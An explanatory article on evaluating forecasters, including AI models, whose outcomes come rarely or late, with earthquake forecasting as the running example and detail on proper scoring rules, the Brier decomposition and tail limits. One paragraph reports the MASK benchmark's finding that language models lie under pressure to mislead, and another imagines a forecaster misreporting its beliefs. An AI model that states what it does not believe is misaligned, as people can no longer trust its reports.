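# Evaluating AI predictors when ground truth arrives rarely or decades late

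## What does it mean to evaluate a forecaster whose answers come late or rarely?

A forecast is a probability stated in advance for a defined event in a defined place and period, such as a 70 per cent chance of rain in Oslo tomorrow. Evaluating a forecaster means comparing its probabilities with the ground truth, the recorded outcomes. One comparison shows little about how good the forecaster is, because a 70 per cent chance of rain is compatible with both a wet day and a dry one. Meteorologists therefore judge forecasters on long runs of forecasts, which are easy to collect for weather. A forecast of rain for tomorrow resolves (its outcome becomes known) tomorrow, and in most climates a year of daily forecasts includes plenty of both wet and dry days.

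In other subjects, outcomes arrive rarely or late. A strong earthquake may strike a given city once in several lifetimes, and a probability for the next thirty years can take that long to check. AI systems now issue forecasts about earthquakes, markets, disease outbreaks and political events, and anyone training such a system or deciding how far to rely on it has to work with whatever outcomes exist.

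### Rare events and distant events

Evidence can be scarce for two reasons. If the event is rare, forecasts resolve on time but almost all of them resolve "no". If the event is distant, no batch of forecasts resolves in full for years, even if the event is common.

Strong earthquakes are extremely rare in any one place. *Assessing annual global M6+ seismicity forecasts* (Taroni, Zechar and Marzocchi, 2014) examined an experiment in which computer models forecast how many strong shallow earthquakes would occur in the coming year in each of 64,800 cells covering the globe. Over four years, the actual totals were 92, 103, 108 and 91. Even if no two earthquakes shared a cell, a forecaster who knew nothing about earthquakes could have predicted none in every cell and been right about more than 99.8 per cent of cells each year.

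The usual remedy is to pool forecasts from many places. Taroni and his co-authors note that a regional experiment in Italy had produced only nine target earthquakes in about four years, while the whole globe produces about a hundred a year. They call pooling "trading space for time", a phrase they borrow from the seismologist D. Jackson. Page (2025), in *At the Testing Frontier*, recommends the same approach for the rates of large earthquakes, which she describes as largely untestable on short time scales even though they matter most to society. But *Forecast verification*, a guide to checking forecasts written by meteorologists, warns that pooling can hide differences in performance between unlike places, and that it weights the result towards the conditions that supply the most data. For example, a model that does well in Japan and badly in Italy would get a respectable global score, because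 Japan has more earthquakes.

Pooling forecasts helps much less when the answers are decades away. The US Geological Survey's public page *What is the difference between earthquake early warning, earthquake forecasts, earthquake probabilities* gives the Los Angeles area a 60 per cent chance of a magnitude 6.7 earthquake within thirty years. The horizon, the time between making a forecast and resolving it, is up to thirty years. Suppose the Survey made such forecasts for a thousand cities today. Every forecast that resolved in the first ten years would resolve "yes", because a "no" requires waiting the full thirty years. An assessor who scored only those forecasts would conclude that the probabilities were far too low.

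An assessor can partly avoid the wait by testing a one-year probability derived from the long-term forecast. If earthquakes arrive at a constant rate, a 60 per cent chance over thirty years corresponds to a rate of −ln(0.4)/30, or about 3 per cent a year. A hundred comparable regions should then have about three such earthquakes next year. But this tests only the one-year probability, and extending the result to thirty years depends entirely on the rate staying constant. That assumption is common practice for earthquakes, and the Survey derives most of its long-term probabilities from average historical rates in this way. For the thirty-year effects of a new technology or a treaty, nobody has a comparable reason to think that next year resembles the twenty-ninth. Long-range forecasts therefore need other methods, such as tests on past data or ways of scoring a forecast before its outcome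 exists, and each of these brings its own assumptions.

### Calibration, discrimination and honesty

A forecaster can be good in some respects and bad in others. The table compares three imaginary forecasters on the same ten cases, and the event happened in four of them.

| Case | Did the event happen? | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Forecaster C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 40% | 60% | 90% |
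| 2 | yes | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| 3 | no | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| 4 | yes | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| 5 | no | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| 6 | no | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| 7 | no | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| 8 | yes | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| 9 | no | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| 10 | no | 40% | 20% | 10% |

Calibration means that events given probability p happen in about a fraction p of cases. Forecaster B is calibrated: the event happened in three of the five cases marked 60 per cent and in one of the five marked 20 per cent. Forecaster C is not, because its 90 per cent cases also came true only three times in five. Forecaster A is calibrated too. It gave 40 per cent every time, and the event happened in four cases out of ten. (The fractions come out exact only because the example is artificial. Ten real cases would prove very little.)

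Forecaster A gave every case the base rate, which is how often events of this kind happen overall. It lacks discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to cases where the event happens than to cases where it does not. Forecaster B's average probability was 50 per cent for the cases where the event happened and 33 per cent for the others, while Forecaster A's was 40 per cent for both. In the global earthquake experiment, the equivalent of Forecaster A would give every cell on Earth a probability of about 0.15 per cent a year. Its predicted total would be about right, but it would give the middle of Siberia the same probability as the coast of Chile.

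Forecaster C sorts the cases exactly as B does but attaches the wrong numbers to them, which is an easier fault to repair than A's. Zhu and Ebert, writing about weather forecasts, point out that statistical correction can in principle always restore calibration but cannot improve a forecaster's ability to separate cases. An assessor who knows C's record can read its 90 per cent as 60 and its 10 per cent as 20, and so obtain B's forecasts. Nobody can do the same for A, whose forecasts are all alike. But someone has to watch C's forecasts resolve to learn that its 90 per cent means 60. When events are rare or distant, that knowledge arrives late or never, so C's fault is harder to correct than it would be in weather forecasting.

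A forecaster is honest if it reports the probability it holds, whether or not that probability is accurate. *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy 1993), an essay on weather forecasting, distinguishes how well a forecast matches the forecaster's judgment from how well it matches what happened. It calls the first "consistency", a word that earthquake forecasters use for something else. If C holds 90 per cent and reports 90 per cent, C is honest but wrong. Suppose that a fourth forecaster privately holds B's probabilities, 60 and 20, but reports 40 every time to avoid committing itself. Its column would be identical to A's. It would be perfectly calibrated but dishonest, and the outcomes would not distinguish it from a forecaster that had no further information.

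The same separation appears in work on language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared what a model stated under pressure to mislead with what it answered when asked neutrally and repeatedly. It counted a contradiction between the two as a lie, and scored accuracy separately by comparing the neutral answer with the facts. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). Those questions had known answers, and a model's neutral reply to such questions is a plausible stand-in for its belief. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that honesty has no working definition when researchers have no insight into what a model takes to be true. Honesty and accuracy are both hard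 to assess when a model gives a probability for an event decades away, because its belief is difficult to read and the outcome does not yet exist.

### Why earthquakes

Seismologists have worked under these conditions for longer than almost anyone, and they turned to probabilities after a long attempt to predict the time, place and size of individual earthquakes. According to the USGS page *Can you predict earthquakes?*, no scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake, and the USGS does not expect that to change in the foreseeable future. *How to quantify earthquake predictability?* (Zhuang and Sornette, 2026) traces the change of aim to the late 1990s. Geller and his colleagues argued in 1997 that reliable prediction of individual earthquakes was unlikely ever to be of practical use. Wyss replied that the earthquake process might still be partly predictable, and that seismologists should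 measure how much. A 1999 debate in *Nature* moved the field towards probabilities and tests on future earthquakes.

Magnitude measures an earthquake's size on a logarithmic scale. Each whole step up means ten times the amplitude on a seismogram and about 32 times the energy, according to USGS's *Earthquake Magnitude, Energy Release, and Shaking Intensity*. Earthquakes also become about ten times rarer with each step. From 2000 to 2021, the world averaged about 1,600 earthquakes a year between magnitude 5 and 5.9, 137 between 6 and 6.9, 14 between 7 and 7.9, and just over one of magnitude 8 or more, based on the counts in USGS's *Lists, Maps, and Statistics*. Four of those 22 years had no earthquake of magnitude 8 or more.

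Seismologists call this regularity the Gutenberg–Richter law. Of all earthquakes above some threshold magnitude m₀, the fraction that reach magnitude m is 10^(−b(m − m₀)), with b usually close to 1. One could therefore test a model on the plentiful small earthquakes and use the law to extrapolate the result to the rare large ones. But this depends on how well the law holds at the largest magnitudes, where the data are thinnest. Most seismologists accept that it tapers off there. Some go further and propose that certain great earthquakes are outliers produced by different dynamics, a hypothesis that Zhuang and Sornette regard as unproven. A model with an excellent record at magnitude 5 could therefore still be badly wrong about magnitude 8.

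Earthquakes also cluster. Large ones set off aftershocks, and the USGS estimates that about 5 per cent of earthquakes worldwide are followed within a week by a larger one nearby. That is useful to know, but an alarm after every earthquake would be false about nineteen times in twenty. Clustering also complicates evaluation, because a single sequence can supply most of the events in a short experiment and so decide its result.

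The standard model of earthquake clustering is ETAS (Epidemic-Type Aftershock Sequence), which adds the rate of earthquakes triggered by earlier ones to a steady background rate: λ(t) = μ + Σ κ(mᵢ) g(t − tᵢ), where λ(t) is the expected rate at time t, μ is the background rate and the sum runs over every past earthquake i. The factor κ grows exponentially with a past earthquake's magnitude mᵢ, and g shrinks with the time since it struck, so large, recent earthquakes raise the rate most. The model draws each new earthquake's magnitude from the Gutenberg–Richter law regardless of what came before, so a foreshock in this model is an earthquake whose chain of triggered events happens to include a larger one.

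*Is the Number of Foreshocks Underestimated?* (2026) states explicitly that in ETAS, foreshocks can be told apart from mainshocks and aftershocks only in hindsight. ETAS has become the usual reference model in earthquake forecasting, so a new model must beat it to show skill.

### The AI systems and the tests

Two families of AI system face these problems. One consists of models trained on earthquake records. Two recent examples are QuakeGen, presented in *Earthquake Aftershock Forecasting using Conditional Generative Models* (2026), and the neural network in *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting* (2026), which forecasts how earthquake sequences unfold. Both use ETAS as a baseline. But Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting*, surveyed about 140 papers and found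 that only about two thirds compared their model with any baseline, usually another machine-learning method or a model of purely random occurrence. Many papers treated the task as ordinary yes-or-no classification and ignored both the scarcity of "yes" cases and the clustering of earthquakes. Zhang and colleagues also mention a network with 13,000 parameters, published in *Nature*, that forecast where aftershocks would occur. Mignan and Broccardo later matched its results with a two-parameter formula.

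The other family consists of language models that answer questions about the world, often after searching for news or running calculations. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), an assessor can score such an answer as a forecast if the question has a resolution criterion and a resolution date, and the model gives its probability using only information from before the forecast date. Assessors then apply a scoring rule such as the Brier score or the log score. Pooling a hundred cells on an earthquake map can test one claim about rates because the cells share one physical process, whereas a hundred questions about elections, drug trials and interest rates share only the forecaster. A good average score on those questions is weaker evidence about the next question if that question is of a new kind.

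For both families, assessors can use three kinds of test. A retrospective test scores a model on past data that its makers could see. A pseudo-prospective test also uses past data, but gives the model only the information available before each forecast date. A prospective test scores forecasts fixed before the outcomes existed. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP) uses this kind of test.

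The choice among types of test is largely a choice about how long to wait. *Design and Implementation of a 25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China* (2025) used 25 years of outcomes that had already happened. The people who build a model for such a test know what happened in those years, though, and Zhang and her co-authors warn that this knowledge can shape the model even when the data from those years do not. The danger is more direct with a language model, because the outcomes may be in its training data. A prospective test removes both dangers but can take thirty years for a thirty-year forecast.

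## What do proper scoring rules guarantee?

A scoring rule turns a forecast's stated probability and the eventual outcome into a score. Some reasonable-looking rules reward misreporting. Suppose the penalty is the absolute difference between the stated probability p and the outcome x, where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the event's true probability is q, the expected penalty is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, which equals q + p(1 − 2q). When q is below one half, this increases with p, so a forecast of 0 has the lowest expected penalty. A forecaster that believes the risk is 30 per cent would therefore do best to report 0.

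A proper scoring rule removes this temptation. Let S(p, x) be the score of forecast p when the outcome is x, where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event has probability q, the expected score is q·S(p, 1) + (1 − q)·S(p, 0). The rule is proper if, for every q, no forecast has a better expected score than p = q. It is strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. When q is the forecaster's own belief, the forecaster cannot improve its expected score by reporting anything else. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit the meteorologist Glenn Brier with the first search for such a rule, in 1950, and John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the definition, in 1956.

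### Two proper scores and the proof

The Brier score of a yes-or-no forecast is (p − x)², where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the event's true probability is q, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its derivative with respect to p is −2q(1 − p) + 2(1 − q)p = 2(p − q), which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the expected score is lowest at p = q. Any other forecast raises the expected score by exactly (p − q)².

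The log score is ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it does not, and higher is better. Its expected value is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), with derivative (q − p)/(p(1 − p)). The derivative is positive when p is below q and negative when p is above q, so the expected score peaks at p = q. Any other forecast lowers the expected score by q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

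There are infinitely many other proper scores. One can be made from any smooth curve over the interval from 0 to 1 that bends downwards throughout. The penalty depends on the tangent to the curve at the forecast p. It is the tangent's height at 1 if the event happens and its height at 0 if it does not, so the expected penalty is the tangent's height at q. The tangent never lies below the curve, so the expected penalty is smallest when the tangent touches the curve at q, which happens when the forecaster reports p = q. The curve p(1 − p) produces the Brier score. Waghmare and Ziegel review the theorem that, apart from some technical exceptions, every proper score comes from a curve of this kind.

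A proper scoring rule guarantees that the true probability gets the best score on average, but it does not settle how to rank forecasters who are all somewhat wrong. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. On a short record, luck can also put the worse forecaster ahead. Proper scores reward forecasters for reporting what they believe, even though those beliefs may be inaccurate. This guarantee of honesty assumes that the forecaster cares only about its expected score and cannot influence the outcome.

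### Splitting the Brier score

An average Brier score mixes together calibration, discrimination and the difficulty of the questions. Murphy showed in 1973 how to separate them, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives a short derivation. Group the forecasts by their stated probability. Let wₖ be the share of all forecasts that fall in group k, pₖ the probability stated there, fₖ the fraction of those events that happened, and f the base rate over all groups. The average penalty within a group is fₖ(1 − pₖ)² + (1 − fₖ)pₖ², which rearranges to (pₖ − fₖ)² + fₖ(1 − fₖ). Averaging over the groups and rearranging the second part gives:

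Brier score = Σ wₖ(pₖ − fₖ)² − Σ wₖ(fₖ − f)² + f(1 − f)

The first term measures miscalibration, the gap between what the forecaster said and what happened. The second measures discrimination, how far the groups differ from the base rate, and it lowers the penalty. The third depends only on the base rate. Meteorologists call the three terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Their values for the three imaginary forecasters who judged the same ten cases are as follows.

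| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Base rate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (always 40%) | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| B (60% or 20%) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| C (90% or 10%) | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

Forecaster C scores worse than Forecaster A, so an assessor who saw only the last column would keep A and discard C, even though C's fault is easier to repair. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) states that any forecaster beats the base rate only if its discrimination term is larger than its miscalibration term.

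A Brier score means little unless it is compared with the base-rate term. In *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), which compares forecasts of solar flares, that term is 0.211, so a Brier score of 0.15 would show considerable skill. In the global earthquake experiment, it is about 0.0015. A model that scored 0.002 there would look almost perfect but do worse than a forecaster who gave every cell the base rate as its probability.

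Real forecasters use many different probabilities, so an assessor has to group them, and the values of the terms depend on the grouping. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) notes that researchers agree on what the terms mean but still dispute their exact form. Its method finds the best recalibration of the forecasts that keeps them in the same order, and counts the resulting improvement in score as miscalibration. This requires no hand-picked groups and works for any proper score, including the log score.

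### An event with probability 0.001

The choice between proper scores matters most when events are rare. In *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) worked through an example with a true probability of 0.001. They chose this figure because it is close to an estimate of the chance of an earthquake above magnitude 5.5 near the Italian city of L'Aquila in the days before one struck in 2009. The table shows how much the expected loss from several forecasts exceeds the expected loss from forecasting the true probability.

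| Forecast | Excess loss, Brier score | Excess loss, log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | infinite |
| 0.0001 | 0.0000008 | 0.0014 |
| 0.001 (true) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.003 | 0.000004 | 0.0009 |
| 0.01 | 0.000081 | 0.0067 |

Under the Brier score, a forecaster who calls the earthquake impossible does better on average than one who overstates its probability threefold. A forecast of 0 beats any forecast above twice the true probability. The log score favors the second forecaster, because a forecast of 0 has some chance of an infinite penalty. Even if the earthquake happens, the Brier penalties are nearly equal, at 1 for the first forecaster and 0.994 for the second.

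The Brier and log scores are both proper, but they weight decisions differently. Any proper score for a yes-or-no event is equivalent to a weighted sum of simpler penalties, each for a decision-maker who acts when the probability exceeds some threshold c. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so only a hundredth of its weight falls on thresholds below 1 per cent. Officials deciding whether to evacuate a city or shut down a reactor may well have thresholds that low. The log score weights thresholds in proportion to 1/(c(1 − c)), which is very large near 0 and near 1.

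In training, the size of these differences matters as well as their order. Training adjusts a model to improve its average reward over many questions, and larger errors can easily obscure one that changes the expected score by only a millionth. If the true probability on an ordinary question is 51 per cent, correcting a forecast from 50 to 51 per cent improves the expected Brier score by 0.0001. This equals the total improvement from correcting forecasts on a hundred disaster questions from 0 to 0.001. Under the log score, the same ordinary correction improves the expected score by 0.0002, while correcting a single disaster forecast from 0.0001 to 0.001 improves it by seven times as much.

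The training signal differs in a similar way. Neural networks usually compute a probability from an unbounded number z, as p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and training changes z in proportion to the slope of the reward. For the log score, the expected slope is q − p. The Brier score multiplies that slope by 2p(1 − p), which makes it about 500 times smaller when p is 0.001. A model trained on the Brier score can therefore stay wrong about rare disasters for a long time.

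This is a good reason to train on the log score when small probabilities matter. However, a single disaster to which the model assigned zero probability makes its average score infinitely bad, and Serafini and colleagues warn that a few observations can dominate unbounded scores. Developers can limit this effect by treating every forecast below some floor, say one in 100,000, as equal to the floor. The score then no longer rewards the model for distinguishing between risks of one in a million and one in 100,000.

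The log score also does not favour caution in general. In the table, a tenfold overestimate is penalised almost five times as heavily as a tenfold underestimate, and this reverses only for forecasts much closer to 0. Someone who considers a missed disaster worse than a false alarm can act on that view by setting a low threshold for action. Trying to build that view into the forecasts instead risks corrupting them, as two examples from earthquake forecasting and economics show.

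### The parimutuel gambling score

For some years, CSEP experiments ranked earthquake models with a score based on parimutuel betting, in which all stakes go into a pool and the winners share it in proportion to what they staked. Zhuang proposed the earthquake version in 2010, and Zechar and Zhuang generalised it in 2014. Each model stakes one unit on every cell of the map, putting its forecast probability p on an earthquake and 1 − p on none. If p̄ is the average forecast of all the models, model i gains pᵢ/p̄ − 1 when an earthquake happens and (1 − pᵢ)/(1 − p̄) − 1 when none does.

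The score could compare probability forecasts with simple alarms, handle models that left some cells blank, and work without an agreed reference model. It also looked fair, since the gains and losses in each cell add up to zero.

Serafini and his co-authors calculated the expected gain of model i:

(pᵢ − p̄)(q − p̄) / (p̄(1 − p̄))

A model gains on average if its forecast lies on the same side of the average forecast as the truth. With only two models, the first model's expected gain is a multiple of (p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)², so the model closer to the truth gains on average and the score is proper. The score is not proper with three or more models. Suppose the true probability is 0.001 and three models forecast 0, 0.001 and 0.003. Their average, 0.00133, is too high, so models that forecast below it gain on average. The expected gain is about 0.00033 for the model that forecast 0 and 0.00008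 for the model that was exactly right. If most competitors overestimate a risk, the best strategy is to underestimate it, and vice versa. The range of wrong forecasts that beat the truth widens as more models enter.

Comparing models in pairs does not solve the problem if every pair consists of a candidate and the same reference model. With a true probability of 0.001 and a reference forecast of 0.004, the candidate with the highest expected gambling score is the one that forecasts 0. Serafini and his colleagues calculated how often this would mislead an assessor with 10,000 cells, a reference forecast of 0.005 and two candidates, one forecasting the true probability of 0.001 and the other a third of that. The gambling score favoured the wrong candidate 33 per cent of the time and the right one almost never. The Brier score favoured the right one 21 per cent of the time and the log score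 30 per cent, and each favoured the wrong one only 0.05 per cent of the time. In the remaining cases, there were too few data to choose between the candidates.

The problem is that a forecaster's own probability changes the average against which its gain is calculated. Subtracting a reference model's score avoids this, because the forecaster's report cannot change the amount subtracted. Information gain, the average difference in log score from a reference model, is therefore still proper.

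### Marking only the disasters

The public often begins to judge forecasters after a catastrophe. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter over their failure to warn the public before the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. An appeals court later acquitted the scientists. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, use the case to introduce a statistical problem. If only the forecasts made before disasters count, the best strategy is to predict disaster every time. When forecasts of a yes-or-no event are scored only in the cases where it happened, a forecast of 100 per cent always gets the best score.

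The problem also affects forecasts of quantities, where it is easier to overlook. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and a larger random part. One forecaster knew the predictable part and used it perfectly. An "extremist" knew it too but always added 2.5, which was 2.5 times the standard deviation of the outcomes. Over all cases, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the perfect forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. Among the highest 5 per cent of outcomes, it was 2.12 for the perfect forecaster and 1.61 for the extremist. The extremist also had the better log score on those cases. The effect disappears when outcomes are so predictable that a good forecaster sees the extremes coming, but earthquakes are not that predictable.

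Giving disasters extra weight is a milder form of the same mistake. If a proper score counts w times as much when the event happens, the best report for an event with true probability q is wq/(wq + 1 − q) instead of q. With a true probability of 0.1 per cent and a weight of 100, the best report is about 9 per cent. Developers who train classifiers on rare events often weight the rare class or show the model extra copies of it, which has the same effect. The resulting probabilities are far too high unless developers correct them by inverting the formula.

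An assessor can safely select cases by the forecast instead of the outcome, for instance by examining every case in which a model gave a probability above 10 per cent. Weighting thresholds is also safe. A full forecast of a quantity such as rainfall gives, for every z, the probability F(z) that the amount will be at most z. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) applies the Brier score to each threshold and adds up the results: ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz, where y is the observed amount and 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. Gneiting and Ranjan proposed a threshold-weighted version in 2011 that multiplies each threshold's contribution by a weight w(z). An assessor interested in floods can give weight only to thresholds above 100 millimetres.

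This remains proper because the weight depends on the threshold, not on the outcome. Each threshold corresponds to a fixed yes-or-no question, such as "more than 100 millimetres?", and the forecaster answers it on dry days as well as wet ones. The score therefore penalises someone who always predicts floods on every dry day. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, a weighted score that counted only thresholds in the highest 5 per cent gave the perfect forecaster a penalty of 0.018 and the extremist 0.575.

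Threshold weights put more emphasis on extremes but add no evidence about them. Lerch and his co-authors found that the ordinary log score often distinguished a correct forecast from an incorrect one better than weighted scores did, even when the weighted scores concentrated on the region of interest. The Neyman–Pearson lemma helps to explain this. If one of two competing distributions is true, the most powerful test between them uses the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to the data, and the logarithm of that ratio is the difference between their log scores. The argument is weaker when both forecasts are wrong, as they usually are, and an assessor may then have good reason to prefer the one that is more accurate about floods.

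### What no score can detect

*Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proves that no proper score can reliably distinguish light tails from heavy ones. The tail of a distribution describes how quickly probabilities fall as outcomes become more extreme. In a light tail they fall exponentially or faster, while in a heavy tail they fall as a power of the outcome's size, so enormous events remain possible. For any true distribution G and any proper score with finite expected values, there are heavier-tailed forecasts whose expected scores are arbitrarily close to G's, provided that forecasters may choose heavier-tailed distributions.

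The proof mixes the truth with a small amount of something worse. Let F have a heavier tail than G, and let M = λF + (1 − λ)G, where λ is a small positive number. Write S(A, B) for the expected penalty of forecast A when B is true. Because expected penalties average over the true distribution, S(M, M) = λS(M, F) + (1 − λ)S(M, G). Propriety implies that S(M, M) is at most S(G, M) and that S(M, F) is at least S(F, F). Combining these facts gives:

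S(M, G) − S(G, G) ≤ λ/(1 − λ) × (S(G, F) − S(F, F))

As λ shrinks, the right-hand side goes to zero, so M's expected score approaches the best possible one. But however small λ is, F still accounts for most of M's probability far enough into the tail, so M keeps the heavier tail.

A forecast can be badly wrong about extreme losses and still have an expected score almost as good as the true distribution's. Suppose that the true chance of a loss greater than x is e^(−x), and that a forecaster mixes into the true distribution one part in a million of a heavier-tailed one, in which that chance is 1/(1 + x)². For a loss above 10, the true and forecast probabilities differ by less than 0.02 per cent. For a loss above 30, the forecast probability is about 11,000 times too high, yet the forecast's expected log score is worse by no more than about one millionth. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) proved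 in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that using several scores together does not solve this problem. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which evaluates AI models that predict whole distributions from tables of data, lists this result among its limitations.

Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023) reply in *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* that the argument is too broad. The same tiny mixture can give a distribution almost any variance, yet nobody concludes that scores are useless for ordinary forecasts. They also attribute the limit to the data. If a forecast differs from the truth by a component of weight λ, and the number of observations times λ is small, the data almost certainly contain nothing from that component. In the example above, a thousand observations would have about a 0.1 per cent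 chance of including even one such case, so no other method could detect the difference either.

This reply is a convincing defence of scores, and it matters in practice because many decisions depend on quantities that can be estimated from data, such as the largest flood in a typical century of records. Brehmer and Strokorb themselves accept that high quantiles may be what users need. But the reply doesn't help people who must prepare for events larger than any on record. Their forecasts depend on an assumption about the tail, and a good average score provides almost no evidence for that assumption.

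When extreme events are fairly plentiful, direct checks can reveal faults that an average score hides. Allen and colleagues propose two checks of calibration above a high threshold. The first compares how often outcomes exceeded the threshold with how often the forecasts implied they would. The second examines whether the outcomes that exceeded it were as large as the forecasts implied. They applied both checks to 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 European weather stations, comparing two statistical corrections of the same weather model. The correction based on a logistic distribution had an average CRPS about 1 per cent better than the one based on a distribution designed for extremes. But its tail was much too light, and it decisively failed both checks at 10 and 15 millimetres. The other correction did far better on the checks, although it also failed the second at 5 millimetres.

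Fifteen millimetres was roughly the 99.5th percentile of earlier rainfall, so a sample of that size would contain around 400 wetter days. Seismologists have records of far fewer than 400 magnitude 8 earthquakes in any one region. The check also tests only calibration, so a forecaster who always reports the long-run distribution of rainfall passes it.

In *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026) instead change what the assessor scores. They divide each of the k largest observations by the (k+1)th largest, which serves as a threshold. If the distribution has a heavy tail, these ratios increasingly follow a power law as the threshold rises, and its exponent describes the tail. Proper scores applied to the ratios can then distinguish between exponents. The method lets the threshold rise as the sample grows, because a fixed one might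 lie in a part of the distribution that does not yet resemble the far tail.

Their method avoids the impossibility result by assuming that the tail follows a power law and that the largest observations show its shape. Thousands of past cases can make this plausible for insurance claims, the example in their paper. But researchers dispute the shape of the tail for the largest earthquakes.

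## How many events does it take to tell forecasters apart?

The true probability earns the best proper score only on average, so an assessor has to wait until the difference between two forecasters is too large to be luck. Suppose each of many similar regions has a 2 per cent chance of a strong earthquake each year. One forecaster gives a probability of 2 per cent and a rival gives 1 per cent. In a region-year (one region observed for one year) with an earthquake, the accurate forecaster's log score is higher than the rival's by ln(0.02/0.01), or 0.693. In a region-year without one, it is lower by ln(0.99/0.98), or 0.01015. The expected advantage is therefore 0.02 × 0.693 − 0.98 × 0.01015, or about 0.0039 per region-year.

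These advantages add up to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability one forecaster gave to the whole record divided by the probability the other gave to it. A ratio of 20 would move someone from even odds between the two forecasters to odds of 20 to 1. Since ln 20 is about 3.0, reaching that ratio takes roughly 765 region-years, which contain about 15 earthquakes. That means 765 years in one region, or under 8 years in 100 independent regions. The table repeats the calculation for other rivals, with the true probability still at 2 per cent.

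| Rival's forecast | Region-years needed | Earthquakes in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 106 | 2 |
| 0.67% | 343 | 7 |
| 1% | 765 | 15 |
| 1.33% | 2,045 | 41 |
| 1.6% | 6,360 | 127 |

When events are rarer, the assessor has to wait longer but needs almost as many events to tell two forecasters apart. If the true probability is 0.1 per cent and the rival says 0.05 per cent, the assessor needs about 15,500 region-years, but still only 15 or 16 earthquakes. For rare events, the expected advantage per event is about ln k − 1 + 1/k, where k is the true probability divided by the rival's. The world has just over one earthquake of magnitude 8 or more a year, so it would take more than a decade to show that a forecast of half that rate was too low.

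The figures in the table are also optimistic, because they describe the average record. After 765 region-years, the likelihood ratio reaches 20 in slightly under half of records, and about one record in six favours the rival. For a 90 per cent chance of reaching 20, the assessor needs about 2,300 region-years and 46 earthquakes.

### When earthquakes come in clusters

The figure of 8 years depends on the 100 regions being independent. Suppose instead that they form 20 groups of five, and that a strong earthquake in one region always sets off strong earthquakes in the other four within the year. The 15 events then amount to three independent sequences. Each region-year with an event doubles the likelihood ratio, so a single sequence multiplies it by 32. If the rival's 1 per cent were correct, 765 independent region-years would produce a misleading ratio of 20 or more about 0.5 per cent of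 the time. The grouped regions would produce one about 7 per cent of the time. The assessor would have to wait 38 years to collect as much evidence from them as 100 independent regions provide in 8.

Real regions are only partly linked. If outcomes within each group of five had a correlation of 0.25, the variance of the total count would double, and the 100 regions would provide about as much information as 50 independent ones. An assessor can allow for this correlation by counting each earthquake sequence once, or by asking forecasters to update their probabilities after every earthquake, which also tests how well they predict aftershocks. But Serafini and colleagues note that the usual likelihood tests for earthquake maps assume the Poisson counts that independent events would produce, and that earlier work found this assumption unrealistic.

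Clustering can also make a forecaster look skilled. *Testing earthquake predictions* (2008) considers a rule that, after any earthquake of magnitude 5.5 or more, predicts another at least as large within 21 days and 50 kilometres. A common test compares a rule's success on the real record with its success after the dates are shuffled at random. Shuffling destroys the clusters, so the rule can beat chance just because earthquakes follow earthquakes. The paper recommends leaving the record as it is and comparing serious predictions with simple rules like this one.

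### Allowing a verdict of "no preference yet"

Serafini and colleagues put a confidence interval around the difference between two forecasters' average scores. The assessor prefers one forecaster only if the whole interval lies on one side of zero. In their example of 10,000 cells, one forecaster gives each cell a probability of 0.001 and so expects 10 earthquakes, while the other gives a third of that probability and expects 3.3. Their log scores would tie if about 6.1 cells had earthquakes. If 12 cells have earthquakes, the 95 per cent interval for the expected number runs from 6.2 to 21, which just excludes the tie, so the assessor prefers the higher forecast. With no earthquakes or one, the assessor prefers the lower forecast. With any number from 2 to 11, the assessor expresses no preference.

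Even if 0.001 is exactly right, the results usually don't settle which forecaster is better. Forcing a choice would be worse, because an assessor who had to name a winner by log score every time would choose the wrong forecaster about 13 per cent of the time, compared with 0.05 per cent when "no preference yet" is allowed.

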